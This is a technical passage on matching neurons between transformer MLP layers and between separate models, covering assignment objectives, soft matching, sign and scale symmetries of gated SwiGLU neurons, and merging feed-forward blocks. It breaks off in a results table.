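where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Entry Pᵢⱼ is 1 if the match pairs neuron i of the earlier block with neuron j of the later one, and 0 otherwise, so the expression equals

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ, with S = W_in W′_inᵀ + W_outᵀ W′_out, or Sᵢⱼ = rᵢ · r′ⱼ + wᵢ · w′ⱼ

Finding P is an ordinary assignment problem. The score of a pair is the inner product of the two read vectors plus that of the two write vectors, and biases add a term bᵢb′ⱼ. A single assignment is enough because P is the only unknown. The columns of W_in and the rows of W_out stay in place because they correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which both blocks share. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers* also leaves them in place for a practical reason, since the residual connections would require reordering many other weights too.

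Maximising inner products is equivalent to minimising squared distance only if every neuron gets a partner. Ignoring write vectors, an earlier neuron with read vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 3 with a later neuron at (3, 0) but only 1 with a later neuron at (1, 0), so its nearest neighbour by inner product is (3, 0) rather than the identical vector. In a complete matching, longer vectors gain no such advantage, because every vector is used exactly once and the lengths contribute the same amount to the total squared distance under any pairing. Cosines or squared distances are better for the nearest-neighbour rules.

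The balance between the two terms also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If read vectors are typically three times as long as write vectors, the read term contributes nine times as much as the write term to the score of a pair whose two cosines are equal. That is appropriate when the aim is to move the raw weights as little as possible. For tracing, there is no reason to favour either term, and averaging the two cosines weights them equally.

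### Why two separate models are harder

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked for reorderings that would let them average two separately trained networks. In a network without a residual stream, each layer reads directly from the neurons of the layer before. The rows of a weight matrix W_ℓ belong to the neurons of one layer and its columns to those of the previous layer, so a reordering of the second network turns W_ℓ into P_ℓ W_ℓ P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ. The total to maximise is

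Σ_ℓ ⟨W_ℓ⁽ᴬ⁾, P_ℓ W_ℓ⁽ᴮ⁾ P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ⟩

where A and B are the two networks. The value of pairing two neurons in one layer now depends on the pairs in the layers on either side. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. Even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best total is out of reach for fast algorithms, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP. A single MLP block has only two weight matrices and one set of neurons between them, and so escapes the difficulty.

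Their solution is coordinate descent. The algorithm starts with every layer in its original order and visits the layers in random order. At each layer it holds all other permutations fixed and solves an assignment problem with the score matrix

W_ℓ⁽ᴬ⁾ P_ℓ₋₁ (W_ℓ⁽ᴮ⁾)ᵀ + (W_ℓ₊₁⁽ᴬ⁾)ᵀ P_ℓ₊₁ W_ℓ₊₁⁽ᴮ⁾

The procedure repeats this until nothing changes, which typically took seconds to a few minutes. It always ends, but the pairing it finds may not be the best. If both neighbouring permutations are the identity, the formula reduces to the matrix S from the single-model case, with read vectors in the first term and write vectors in the second.

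Ainsworth and colleagues also matched neurons by their activations. Each layer's activations form a separate assignment problem, so layers can be matched independently even between separate models. They judged each match by the barrier, which is how far the loss rises above that of the two original networks along a straight line between their weights. Matching by weights and matching by activations gave similar results, although matching by weights uses no data. Matching reduced the barrier by 67% on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and removed it for sufficiently wide networks on the smaller CIFAR-10.

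For two transformers there is a further unknown, since their residual streams need not use the same coordinates. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore add a rotation O of the second model's stream. Their objective for a feed-forward block is

⟨W_in⁽ᴬ⁾, P W_in⁽ᴮ⁾ Oᵀ⟩ + ⟨W_out⁽ᴬ⁾, O W_out⁽ᴮ⁾ Pᵀ⟩

Every block shares the same O, which links the permutations in different blocks. Reordering neurons alone often left a barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models, but adding the rotation and a similar treatment of attention heads produced paths with little or no barrier. For two layers of one model, O is the identity and the problem is again a single assignment.

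### Soft matching

A soft matching replaces the zeros and ones in P with fractions, so one unit can be partly matched to several others. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, derive such a rule from optimal transport, the theory of how best to move material from one set of places to another. Each of the Nₓ units in one layer holds 1/Nₓ of the material, and each of the N_y units in the other must receive 1/N_y. The rule minimizes the sum, over all pairs of units, of the amount moved times the squared distance between the two units' activations over a set of inputs. For example, with two earlier and three later units, each earlier unit sends 1/2 and each later unit receives 1/3. A1 could send 1/3 to B1 and 1/6 to B2, while A2 sends 1/6 to B2 and 1/3 to B3.

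When both layers have the same number of units, however, splitting a unit across several matches gains nothing. Khosla and Williams explain that the optimal plan is an ordinary permutation, except in degenerate cases such as ties. Plain optimal transport therefore matches the neurons of two equally wide MLP blocks one to one.

To get fractions anyway, one can add a term that rewards spreading. The usual algorithm is Sinkhorn iteration. It replaces each score s by exp(s/τ), where τ is a temperature, then divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and continues alternating until all rows and columns add up to 1. For the three-by-three table and τ = 0.1, the result is:

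| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The largest entries reproduce the optimal assignment, but A1–B1 keeps a weight of 0.17. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the table approaches the optimal assignment, and as τ grows very large, every entry approaches 1/3. The entries don't measure how good a match is. A3–B3 has the largest weight but a score of only 0.4, because every row has to add up to 1 and A3's other options are worse.

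In merging, a soft match, unlike a permutation, generally changes what a block computes even before the averaging, because it mixes several neurons into one. Splitting a ReLU neuron need not change the computation. Theus and colleagues point out that ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1, so two scaled copies of the neuron can replace the original exactly. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, does not have this property. Theus and colleagues nevertheless found that soft permutations can improve the merged model's performance, so the closer fit between the two blocks may outweigh a small change to each.

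### Units with no partner

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) showed in *Convergent Learning* that a complete one-to-one matching can force some units into poor pairs. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting points and computed the correlations between units in the same layer of different networks. They then compared each unit's nearest neighbour with its partner in an optimal one-to-one matching. For most units, especially those with high correlations, both methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. One possible explanation they give is that one network may use six units to represent human faces and the other only five, so the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

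Many units had no good match under either rule. The share of units with no correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. These comparisons were between the same layers of networks trained on the same task, so there is little reason to expect a complete set of good pairs between different layers of a transformer.

For tracing, leaving a unit unmatched is therefore better than accepting a poor pair. The simplest method is to solve the assignment and then drop every pair below a threshold. Another is to subtract the threshold from all scores, set negative results to zero, solve the assignment, and drop the pairs with a value of zero. With a threshold of 0.75, the first method keeps A1–B2 and A2–B1, which both score 0.8. The second keeps only A1–B1, because it exceeds the threshold by 0.15, while the other two pairs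 exceed it by a combined 0.10. Subtracting first thus tends to leave fewer but stronger pairs than dropping pairs afterwards.

If the two sets differ in size, as with two SAEs of different widths, a rectangular version of the assignment problem pairs every unit in the smaller set with a different unit in the larger set and leaves the rest unmatched. Some of these pairs can still be poor matches, so a similarity threshold is still useful.

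### Features that split or merge

One-to-one rules also fail when one unit corresponds to several. Suppose a feature for pets fires on 100 tokens in the earlier layer, and in the next layer one feature fires on the 50 about cats and another on the 50 about dogs. Each later feature has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 with the pets feature, but a one-to-one rule can keep only one of the two pairs. Matching each later feature to its nearest neighbour in the earlier layer pairs both with the pets feature. When several earlier features merge into one, the search has to go from the earlier layer to the later one.

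Nearest-neighbour scores are hard to compare between layers of different sizes, because a larger set offers more chances of a good partner. Khosla and Williams give an example with two sets of three units each, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a set Z of six units. The average nearest-neighbour score is 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, although the score between X and Y is 0. Soft matching gives X and Y a score of 0.5 each against Z, because each has counterparts for only half of the units in Z. A count of features with a good parent should therefore come with the sizes of both dictionaries.

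Li and colleagues used regression to find corresponding groups of units. They predicted each unit's activation as a weighted sum of activations in the other network, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A reasonably accurate prediction took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty. The networks may have learned different things there, or the regression may have settled on a poor solution, and Li and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Regression can match a unit to two others whose sum it equals, even if its correlation with each is moderate, but it requires activations and a separate fit for each unit.

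### From 2015 to the most recent work

Ainsworth and colleagues credit Ashmore and Gashler, who published in the same year as Li and colleagues, with first using matching algorithms to align network units. Most work since has compared separate networks. Khosla and Williams tested whether single neurons are the right units to match. As they gradually rotated one image classifier's activations, which mixes its neurons but preserves the overall geometry, its best matching score with another classifier fell steadily. Individual neurons in separately trained networks therefore resemble each other more than arbitrary mixtures do.

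Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that weight matching performs as well as activation matching only on trained networks, because it relies on large weights that appear later in training. This matters little for layers of a finished model, but it is a reason not to use weights alone on early training checkpoints.

*DeepWeightFlow* (2026) applies Git Re-Basin, an existing matching algorithm, to a collection of trained networks to put their neurons in a common order, and then trains a generative model to produce new weights. Crisostomi aligns several networks to a shared reference order, so that matching from the first to the second, on to the third and back to the first returns every neuron to itself. Matching each pair separately does not guarantee this, and chaining matches over several layers has the same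 problem.

Other studies change what the algorithm optimises. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) computes soft matches between layers and between their neurons at the same time, so the layer pairs don't have to be chosen beforehand. When matching adjacent layers, the pairs are already fixed, but the method could help choose which blocks to merge.

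Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, look for the neuron ordering in which two networks interfere least, rather than pairing similar neurons. In this ordering, the weights of each network respond as little as possible to the activations of the other, so adding the weights lets both computations run side by side in one network. How much a pair contributes depends on the other pairs in the matching, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem, much harder than the linear kind. They solve it approximately by allowing fractional matches and repeatedly moving towards the solution of an ordinary assignment problem, then convert the result into a permutation. The method merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on images of clothing, a case in which weight matching struggled. Adjacent MLP blocks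 also do different work, so the approach might suit them too, but the experiments merged only separate networks, not layers within one.

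## What gated activations change

An ordinary MLP neuron has one read vector, but most recent language models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron has two and multiplies their readings. Matching gated neurons is still an assignment problem, but two of them can compute exactly the same function with activations of opposite sign. Their Pearson correlation is then −1, the lowest possible score, even though they match perfectly.

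### The gated neuron

The most common gated block, SwiGLU, computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ again multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The nonlinearity SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), also known as Swish, is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. Neuron i has a gate vector gᵢ (a row of W_gate), an up vector uᵢ (a row of W_up) and a down vector dᵢ (a column of W_down). Written neuron by neuron, the block is

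y = Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ, with hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

The gate and up vectors both read from the residual stream, and the down vector is the write vector. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's hidden value hᵢ can be strongly negative when the gate input gᵢ · x is large and the up input uᵢ · x is below zero. The neuron then subtracts a multiple of its down vector from the stream.

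*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU by combining an older gating idea with newer nonlinearities. Shazeer replaced the feed-forward blocks of T5, a 12-layer text model, with gated ones. A gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two, so he reduced the width from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the parameter count the same. After full pre-training, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, which uses GELU in place of SiLU. A bilinear block, which has no nonlinearity, also beat ReLU, at 1.648. Shazeer did not explain these improvements.

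Papers name the three matrices differently. Shazeer calls them W, V and W₂, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) numbers them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call the up and down matrices "in" and "out". *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* swaps the names "up" and "gate".

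| Source | Gate (inside the nonlinearity) | Up (linear) | Down (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | W | V | W₂ |
| *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* | W⁽¹⁾ | W⁽²⁾ | W⁽³⁾ |
| Gerstner and Schütze | w_gate | w_in | w_out |
| *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* | W^up | V^gate | W^down |

Confusing the first two columns causes errors because the gate and up vectors have different symmetries. Checking the model's code is the safest way to tell which matrix feeds the nonlinearity.

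### Changes that leave the function intact

Reordering the neurons works as before, provided that all three matrices follow the same order. For any permutation matrix P,

SiLU(P W_gate x) ⊙ (P W_up x) = P (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

because both SiLU and ⊙ act on each coordinate separately. Replacing W_down by W_down Pᵀ then cancels the P. Lau and Su point out that a general rotation of the hidden layer would not work, since rotating two vectors and then multiplying them coordinate by coordinate differs from multiplying first and rotating afterwards.

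A gated neuron also has a freedom that has nothing to do with order. For any number c other than zero,

SiLU(g · x) (c u · x) (d / c) = SiLU(g · x) (u · x) d

so one can multiply the up vector by c and divide the down vector by c without changing the output. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this for a whole block as multiplication by any invertible diagonal matrix, which may have negative entries. With c = −1, the up and down vectors both change sign, and Gerstner and Schütze list this flip among the basic properties of gated neurons.

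With SiLU, rescaling the gate vector changes the neuron's output in a way that rescaling the up or down vector cannot undo. Doubling the gate input from 1 to 2 multiplies SiLU by 2.41, while doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies it by 0.89. With ReLU, the gate vector can be multiplied by any positive number if the down vector is divided by it, as with the read and write vectors of an ungated ReLU neuron. In a bilinear block, the hidden value is (g · x)(u · x), where g is the gate vector and u is the up vector. Either one can be multiplied by any non-zero number if the down vector is divided by it, and swapping g and u leaves the output unchanged.

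| Block | Freedom of the up vector | Freedom of the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | any non-zero factor | none |
| Gated ReLU | any non-zero factor | any positive factor |
| Bilinear | any non-zero factor | any non-zero factor, or a swap with up |

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes when a factor applied to a hidden unit can move into the weights before it. In SwiGLU and GEGLU blocks, the up matrix can absorb any factor. In an ungated ReLU block, the read matrix can absorb only non-negative factors, and in an ungated GELU block, only 0 and 1. Sign flips are therefore a problem only in gated models, and a matching method that works well on GPT-2, which has ungated GELU blocks, may miss true partners in Llama.

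The signs are as arbitrary as the order of the neurons. Under the usual random initialisation, a neuron and its sign-flipped copy are equally likely starting points, and common optimisers such as Adam would train the two in exactly mirrored ways. If two layers contain the same neuron, the two versions should therefore have opposite signs about half the time.

Results by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They gave several gated models multiple-choice questions and looked for hidden units whose value was either highest or lowest on the correct answer. The two groups of units had very similar distributions across layers.

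### Equal neurons with opposite activations

Let the input be x = (1, 2), and compare a neuron A in the earlier layer with a neuron B in the later one:

| | Gate | Up | Down | Hidden value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.731 · 2 = 1.46 | (2.92, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) | 0.731 · (−4) = −2.92 | (2.92, 0) |

B is A with c = −2, so the outputs agree for every input. B's hidden value is always −2 times A's, so their correlation is −1 on any text.

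This can also cause other neurons to be mismatched. Suppose the two layers contain another correct pair, C and D, with a correlation of 0.6, while A with D and C with B each have a correlation of 0.1. The correlations of the correct pairs sum to −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and those of the wrong pairs sum to 0.2. An optimal assignment therefore matches A with D and C with B.

Taking the absolute value of each correlation fixes this case, since A–B then scores 1. But a neuron E with gate (1, 0), up (0, −1) and down (2, 0) also has a correlation of −1 with A, so it scores 1 too, even though its output, (−2.92, 0), is the exact opposite of A's. Multiplying the signed correlation by the cosine of the two down vectors distinguishes B from E, because a flip changes the sign of both factors. The result is (−1) · (−1) = 1 for B and (−1) · 1 = −1 for E.

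Another approach is to give all neurons a standard sign before computing any scores. One possible rule is to flip each neuron whose gate and down vectors have a negative cosine. This flips B and leaves A unchanged, but it is unreliable for real neurons. Gerstner and Schütze measured these cosines in 12 models and found that the typical value was fairly close to zero, where a small difference between two similar neurons can reverse the sign. A better rule may be to make each neuron's strongest activation positive. In many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied individually, the strongest activation of one sign was much stronger than the strongest of the other. For neurons where the two are similar, it is safer to choose the sign separately for each candidate pair.

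Weights alone are enough for a third remedy, which multiplies three cosines:

s = cos(g, g′) · cos(u, u′) · cos(d, d′)

For A and B this gives 1 · (−1) · (−1) = 1, and for A and E it gives −1. The scale c has no effect, since cosines ignore length. But s is also 1 if the gate and up vectors are reversed and the down vectors agree, and under SiLU that is a different function. A neuron with gate (−1, 0), up (0, −1) and down (2, 0) adds only (1.08, 0) for the input (1, 2). A match should therefore also require cos(g, g′) to be positive. Thresholds need adjusting too, because three cosines of 0.8 multiply to 0.51. Taking the cube root of a positive product returns it to the scale of a single cosine.

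### Where to measure activations

A gated block has three values to record on each token: the gate input g · x, the up input u · x, and the hidden value h, which is the up input multiplied by the gate input after the nonlinearity. The gate input avoids the sign problem because SiLU fixes the gate vector's sign and scale. It is also informative even when the gate is closed. But it contains no information about the up vector, and two neurons with the same gate vector can respond to different things. The up input has an arbitrary sign and does not show whether the gate is open.

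The hidden value depends on both read vectors and determines what the neuron adds to the stream, but its sign is also arbitrary. As with activations after a ReLU, matching neurons by their hidden values probably requires more text than matching them by their gate inputs.

It may be tempting to match gate inputs with gate inputs and up inputs with up inputs separately. The two matchings can give different orders, however. Suppose the layers contain these neurons:

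| | Gate | Up |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Matching by gate vectors pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, while matching by up vectors pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Applying both orders would swap the up vectors of B1 and B2, creating two neurons that were never in the model. If B1 and B2 have down vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their block adds (0.73, 3.52) for the input (1, 2). After the separate reordering, it adds (1.46, 1.76). To use both gate and up vectors, one can add the gate correlation to the absolute value of the up correlation for every pair, then solve a single assignment with the sums.

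*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers* correlates hidden values in the SwiGLU model OLMo-7B and applies the resulting permutation to all three matrices. It maximises signed correlation and has no step to adjust signs or scales. A flipped partner such as B would therefore receive the lowest possible score, and the method would instead match another neuron whose activations happened to correlate positively.

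A high correlation between hidden values is also weaker evidence for merging than it seems, because merging averages the weights rather than the hidden values. Suppose one neuron has gate vector a and up vector b, and another has gate vector b and up vector a. When a · x and b · x are both large and positive, SiLU is close to the identity, so the neurons nearly agree. For a · x = 5 and b · x = 6, their hidden values are 29.8 and 29.9. For a · x = 10 and b · x = 1, they are still fairly close, at 10.0 and 7.3. But the averaged neuron has (a + b)/2 as both its gate and up vectors, so its hidden value in the second case is 30.1, three to four times the original values.

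Measures based on when a neuron fires need a new definition of firing for gated neurons, because their hidden values are rarely exactly zero. Firing has to mean that the absolute value exceeds some threshold. But strong positive and strong negative values of the same neuron can have opposite effects. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" if its hidden value is negative and suppresses it if the value is positive. Recording the tokens with strong positive activations and those with strong negative activations as two separate sets distinguishes these effects. For a flipped pair, the positive set of one neuron then corresponds to the negative set of the other.

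### Matching all three weight vectors

The weight-based objective for two ungated blocks has a read term and a write term. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, extend it to SwiGLU by adding a third term. With primes for the second block, they minimise

‖W_gate − P W′_gate‖² + ‖W_up − P W′_up‖² + ‖W_down − W′_down Pᵀ‖²

This is equivalent to a linear assignment problem with the scores

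Sᵢⱼ = gᵢ · g′ⱼ + uᵢ · u′ⱼ + dᵢ · d′ⱼ

Horoi and colleagues used this to transfer reasoning skills between language models. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with additional training in reasoning. Subtracting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights from Nemotron-Nano's leaves a "skill vector". They aligned the feed-forward neurons and attention heads of Tulu3-8B with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then added the skill vector to Tulu3's weights. Tulu3's average accuracy on six mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 63.3% with the skill vector but no alignment, to 63.8% with alignment by activations, and to 64.4% with alignment by weights.

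These gains are small and can't be attributed to the SwiGLU step, because the alignment also rotated and rescaled the attention heads. The SwiGLU step only permutes neurons and does not correct their signs. A and B therefore score 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, although they are functionally identical, whereas a second copy of A would score 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The lack of sign correction probably did little harm in this experiment, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu3 were both fine-tuned from the same base model, so most neurons presumably still had the same position and sign in both. Two layers of one model don't have a common origin that would align their neurons in this way.

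Li and Shen include the rescaling of up and down vectors among their symmetries, but their method does not obviously solve the sign problem either. It first finds the permutation from the weights, then holds it fixed while gradient descent learns the continuous transformations. If the permutation step rejects a flipped partner, learning a scale later cannot restore the match. A scale also cannot move gradually from 1 to −1, because it would have to pass through zero, where the down vector would become infinite.

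Both problems disappear if we remove the scale first and choose the sign inside the score. Multiply each neuron's up vector by

c = √(‖d‖ / ‖u‖)

and divide its down vector by the same number. The two vectors then have equal length, and the only remaining freedom is the sign. Flipping the later neuron changes the sign of both u · u′ and d · d′, so the better of the two signs gives

Sᵢⱼ = gᵢ · g′ⱼ + |uᵢ · u′ⱼ + dᵢ · d′ⱼ|

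The absolute value surrounds the sum because a neuron's up and down vectors have to change sign together. Since each pair's sign depends only on that pair, matching is still an ordinary linear assignment problem. In the example, balancing gives A the up vector (0, 1.41) and the down vector (1.41, 0), and gives B the negatives of both. Their score is 1 + |−2 − 2| = 5, the same as A would get with an exact copy of itself. A and E score 1 because their up and down terms cancel.

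*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proposes this kind of balancing for gradient-based scores, which researchers use to decide which parts of a network are important. Kim proves that rescaling the up and down vectors can put the gradient scores of SwiGLU neurons in any order without changing the model's outputs, as long as the gradients involved are not zero. His most extreme pruning result came from attention heads, which have a similar symmetry. Two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but gradient scores selected different heads for removal, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% for one version and 94.84% for the other. It is therefore better to balance the vectors before using gradient scores to choose which neurons to match.

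Unequal scales can also enter a model after training. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that the code for AWQ, a method for storing models at lower numerical precision, moves scaling factors into the up matrix of SwiGLU blocks, so the lengths of up and down vectors in an AWQ checkpoint partly reflect the compression software.

### Applying the match before averaging

Before merging two matched neurons, one has to convert the weights of the later one. If neuron j is the partner of neuron i, and cᵢ is the factor that brings its up vector to the sign and scale of neuron i, the averaged neuron has

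- gate vector (gᵢ + g′ⱼ) / 2
- up vector (uᵢ + cᵢ u′ⱼ) / 2
- down vector (dᵢ + d′ⱼ / cᵢ) / 2

For A and B, the correct factor is −½. Leaving it out, or correcting only the sign, changes the result for the input (1, 2) as follows:

| Correction applied to B | Averaged up vector | Averaged down vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.37, 0) |
| Sign only | (0, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) | (3.29, 0) |
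| Sign and scale | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2.92, 0) |

Without a sign correction, the merged neuron pushes the residual stream slightly in the wrong direction, even though both original neurons computed the same function. Correcting the sign removes most of the error.

Real pairs are rarely exact copies, so cᵢ has to be estimated. Horoi and colleagues solve this problem for the query and key matrices of attention heads, and their equation carries over to the up and down vectors of a neuron. Minimising ‖u − c u′‖² + ‖d − d′/c‖² over c leads to

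c⁴ ‖u′‖² − c³ (u · u′) + c (d · d′) − ‖d′‖² = 0

For A and B this is 4c⁴ + 2c³ − 2c − 1 = 0, which has two real solutions, c = −0.5 and c ≈ 0.79. The squared distance is 0 at −0.5 and 17.3 at 0.79. A solver restricted to positive factors would return 0.79 and miss the match.

The choice of a common scale matters again if fine-tuning follows the merge. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled the up and down matrices of small SwiGLU models without changing their outputs, then trained them. In a rescaled 48-layer model, ordinary training ended with a perplexity about 35 points higher than training that corrected for the rescaling. The corrected run nearly matched the unscaled baseline of 28.5. Each setting was run only once, and the rescaling was deliberate, so the effect after a merge may be much smaller. Balanced vectors are still a sensible default because they avoid pairing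 very long up vectors with very short down vectors.

### What the three vectors reveal about a pair

Gerstner and Schütze compared the gate, up and down vectors within each neuron, using models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In most neurons, the gate and up vectors were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors can still detect the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these as its gate and up vectors can check for (1, 1) twice, and its hidden value is strongly positive only if both checks succeed, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking". One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well", and its strongest activation among the examined texts was on "Oh", where "well" came next.

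Because of double checking, comparing gate vectors alone can miss a true correspondence. Two neurons may detect the same concept with different pairs of perpendicular vectors, or with the same pair in swapped roles. For tracing, a researcher can also compute the cosine between one neuron's gate vector and the other's up vector. Neurons matched this way would still be poor candidates for merging, as the swapped neurons above showed.

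Neither flipping nor rescaling by c changes the cosine between a neuron's own up and down vectors, so two neurons with the same function must have the same value. Gerstner and Schütze use this cosine to separate what they call enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they detect, from depletion neurons, which weaken it. Suppose an enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron share their gate and up vectors but have opposite down vectors. Their hidden values have a correlation of 1, but one neuron adds what the other removes. Comparing their cosines reveals the difference. Similar cosines are only weak evidence that two neurons have the same function, however, because thousands of unrelated neurons can have similar values.

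The expected number of good partners also depends on where the two layers are in the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of all neurons wrote to a direction similar to one they read (using a cosine cutoff of 0.5), rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons strengthened the direction of their up vector, controlled by a roughly perpendicular gate. In the last few layers the balance shifted towards depletion, and the same trend appeared in all 12 models. Adjacent layers in the early-middle range at least contain similar kinds of neurons, but matching across the late transition may leave more units without a partner. This is a guess from the proportions, because Gerstner and Schütze did not match neurons between layers.

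Gating also splits the coupling score in two. An earlier neuron with hidden value h and down vector d changes a later neuron's gate input by h (g′ · d) and its up input by h (u′ · d), ignoring normalisation and the attention block in between. The first coupling helps open or close the later neuron, and the second changes the size and possibly the sign of its hidden value. Neither dot product is very informative without h. For example, a later neuron with gate (1, 0) has a gate coupling of 2 with A and −1 with B, but for the input (1, 2) both raise its gate input by 2.92, because B's hidden value and coupling are both negative.

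## Matching neurons to merge feed-forward layers

If neurons in neighbouring MLP blocks compute the same things, one block should be able to replace several blocks. Neha Verma, Kenton Murray and Kevin Duh tried this in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, merging MLP blocks (which they call feed-forward sublayers) in three trained models. They did each merge both with and without matching the neurons first. The paper is a preprint whose record, last revised in March 2025, lists no journal or conference.

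### The procedure

Merging k blocks into one removes k − 1 of them. GPT-2 Large, a language model, has 36 MLP blocks with 5,120 neurons each. To remove a third of them, Verma, Murray and Duh merged 13 adjacent blocks:

1. They ran 10,000 tokens through the model and recorded each neuron's value just before the nonlinearity. A single pass provides the data for every layer, about 1.8 billion numbers.
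2. They took a window of 13 adjacent blocks, made its first block the anchor, and correlated the anchor's neurons with those of each of the other 12 blocks.
3. For each of the 12 resulting tables, they computed the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.
4. They reordered the neurons of the 12 blocks to follow the anchor, then averaged the weights of all 13.
5. They put the averaged block in all 13 positions and stored it only once, which is known as tying the weights.
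6. They did the same for each of the 24 possible windows and kept the merged model that scored best on validation data.
7. They fine-tuned this model for up to 100,000 steps.

If block 0 is the anchor and Pᵢ is the permutation that reorders block i, the averaged weights are

W_in* = (W_in⁽⁰⁾ + Σᵢ Pᵢ W_in⁽ⁱ⁾) / k

W_out* = (W_out⁽⁰⁾ + Σᵢ W_out⁽ⁱ⁾ Pᵢᵀ) / k

where i runs from 1 to k − 1. The biases of the read vectors follow the same order. The constant c that each block adds at the end has one entry per coordinate of the residual stream, so its average needs no reordering.

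Each layer keeps its own attention block, and the model still runs the shared MLP block 13 times per token. The merged model therefore uses less memory but is no faster.

The procedure matches each block to the anchor rather than to its neighbour. In a window from layer 22 to layer 34, with layer 22 as the anchor, a neuron in layer 33 and one in layer 34 are grouped together only if both are matched to the same neuron in layer 22. Even if they are nearly identical, they can be put in different groups because nothing in layer 22 resembles them. This is acceptable for merging, which needs groups of 13 neurons that fit together as a whole, but matching neighbouring layers directly is better for tracing features from one layer to the next.

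### Why only the hidden units move

The matching reorders the neurons inside each block and leaves the residual stream alone. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, explain what would happen otherwise. A block that receives x and computes y passes on x + y. Reordering the coordinates of this sum with a permutation P gives

P(x + y) = Px + Py

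so x needs the same reordering as y. But x is itself a sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, and the next block will read from the result. The same P must therefore apply to every weight matrix that touches the stream, from the embedding to the output layer, and to the gains of the normalisation layers as well. A block's hidden units have no such connections to the rest of the model, and each block can have its own permutation.

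Verma and Elbayad merged BERT models trained from different random starting points, so they needed to permute the residual stream because its coordinates may differ between models. They considered estimating this permutation from the activations after the embedding, after the last layer, or from all layers together. They also tried a separate permutation at each residual connection, although this changes what the model computes. Matching layers within one model requires no permutation of the stream, because all blocks already use the same coordinates.

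### Results with and without matching

Besides GPT-2 Large, Verma, Murray and Duh merged blocks in a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies images and in a Chinese–English translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. They scored GPT-2 by perplexity and the translation model by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. All scores below were measured after fine-tuning. The last column shows the share of the performance loss that matching avoided. In the first row, the vision transformer lost 2.5 points without matching and 1.1 with it, so matching avoided 1.4 of the 2.5 points, or 56%.

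| Model | Unmerged | Blocks removed | Without matching | With matching | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
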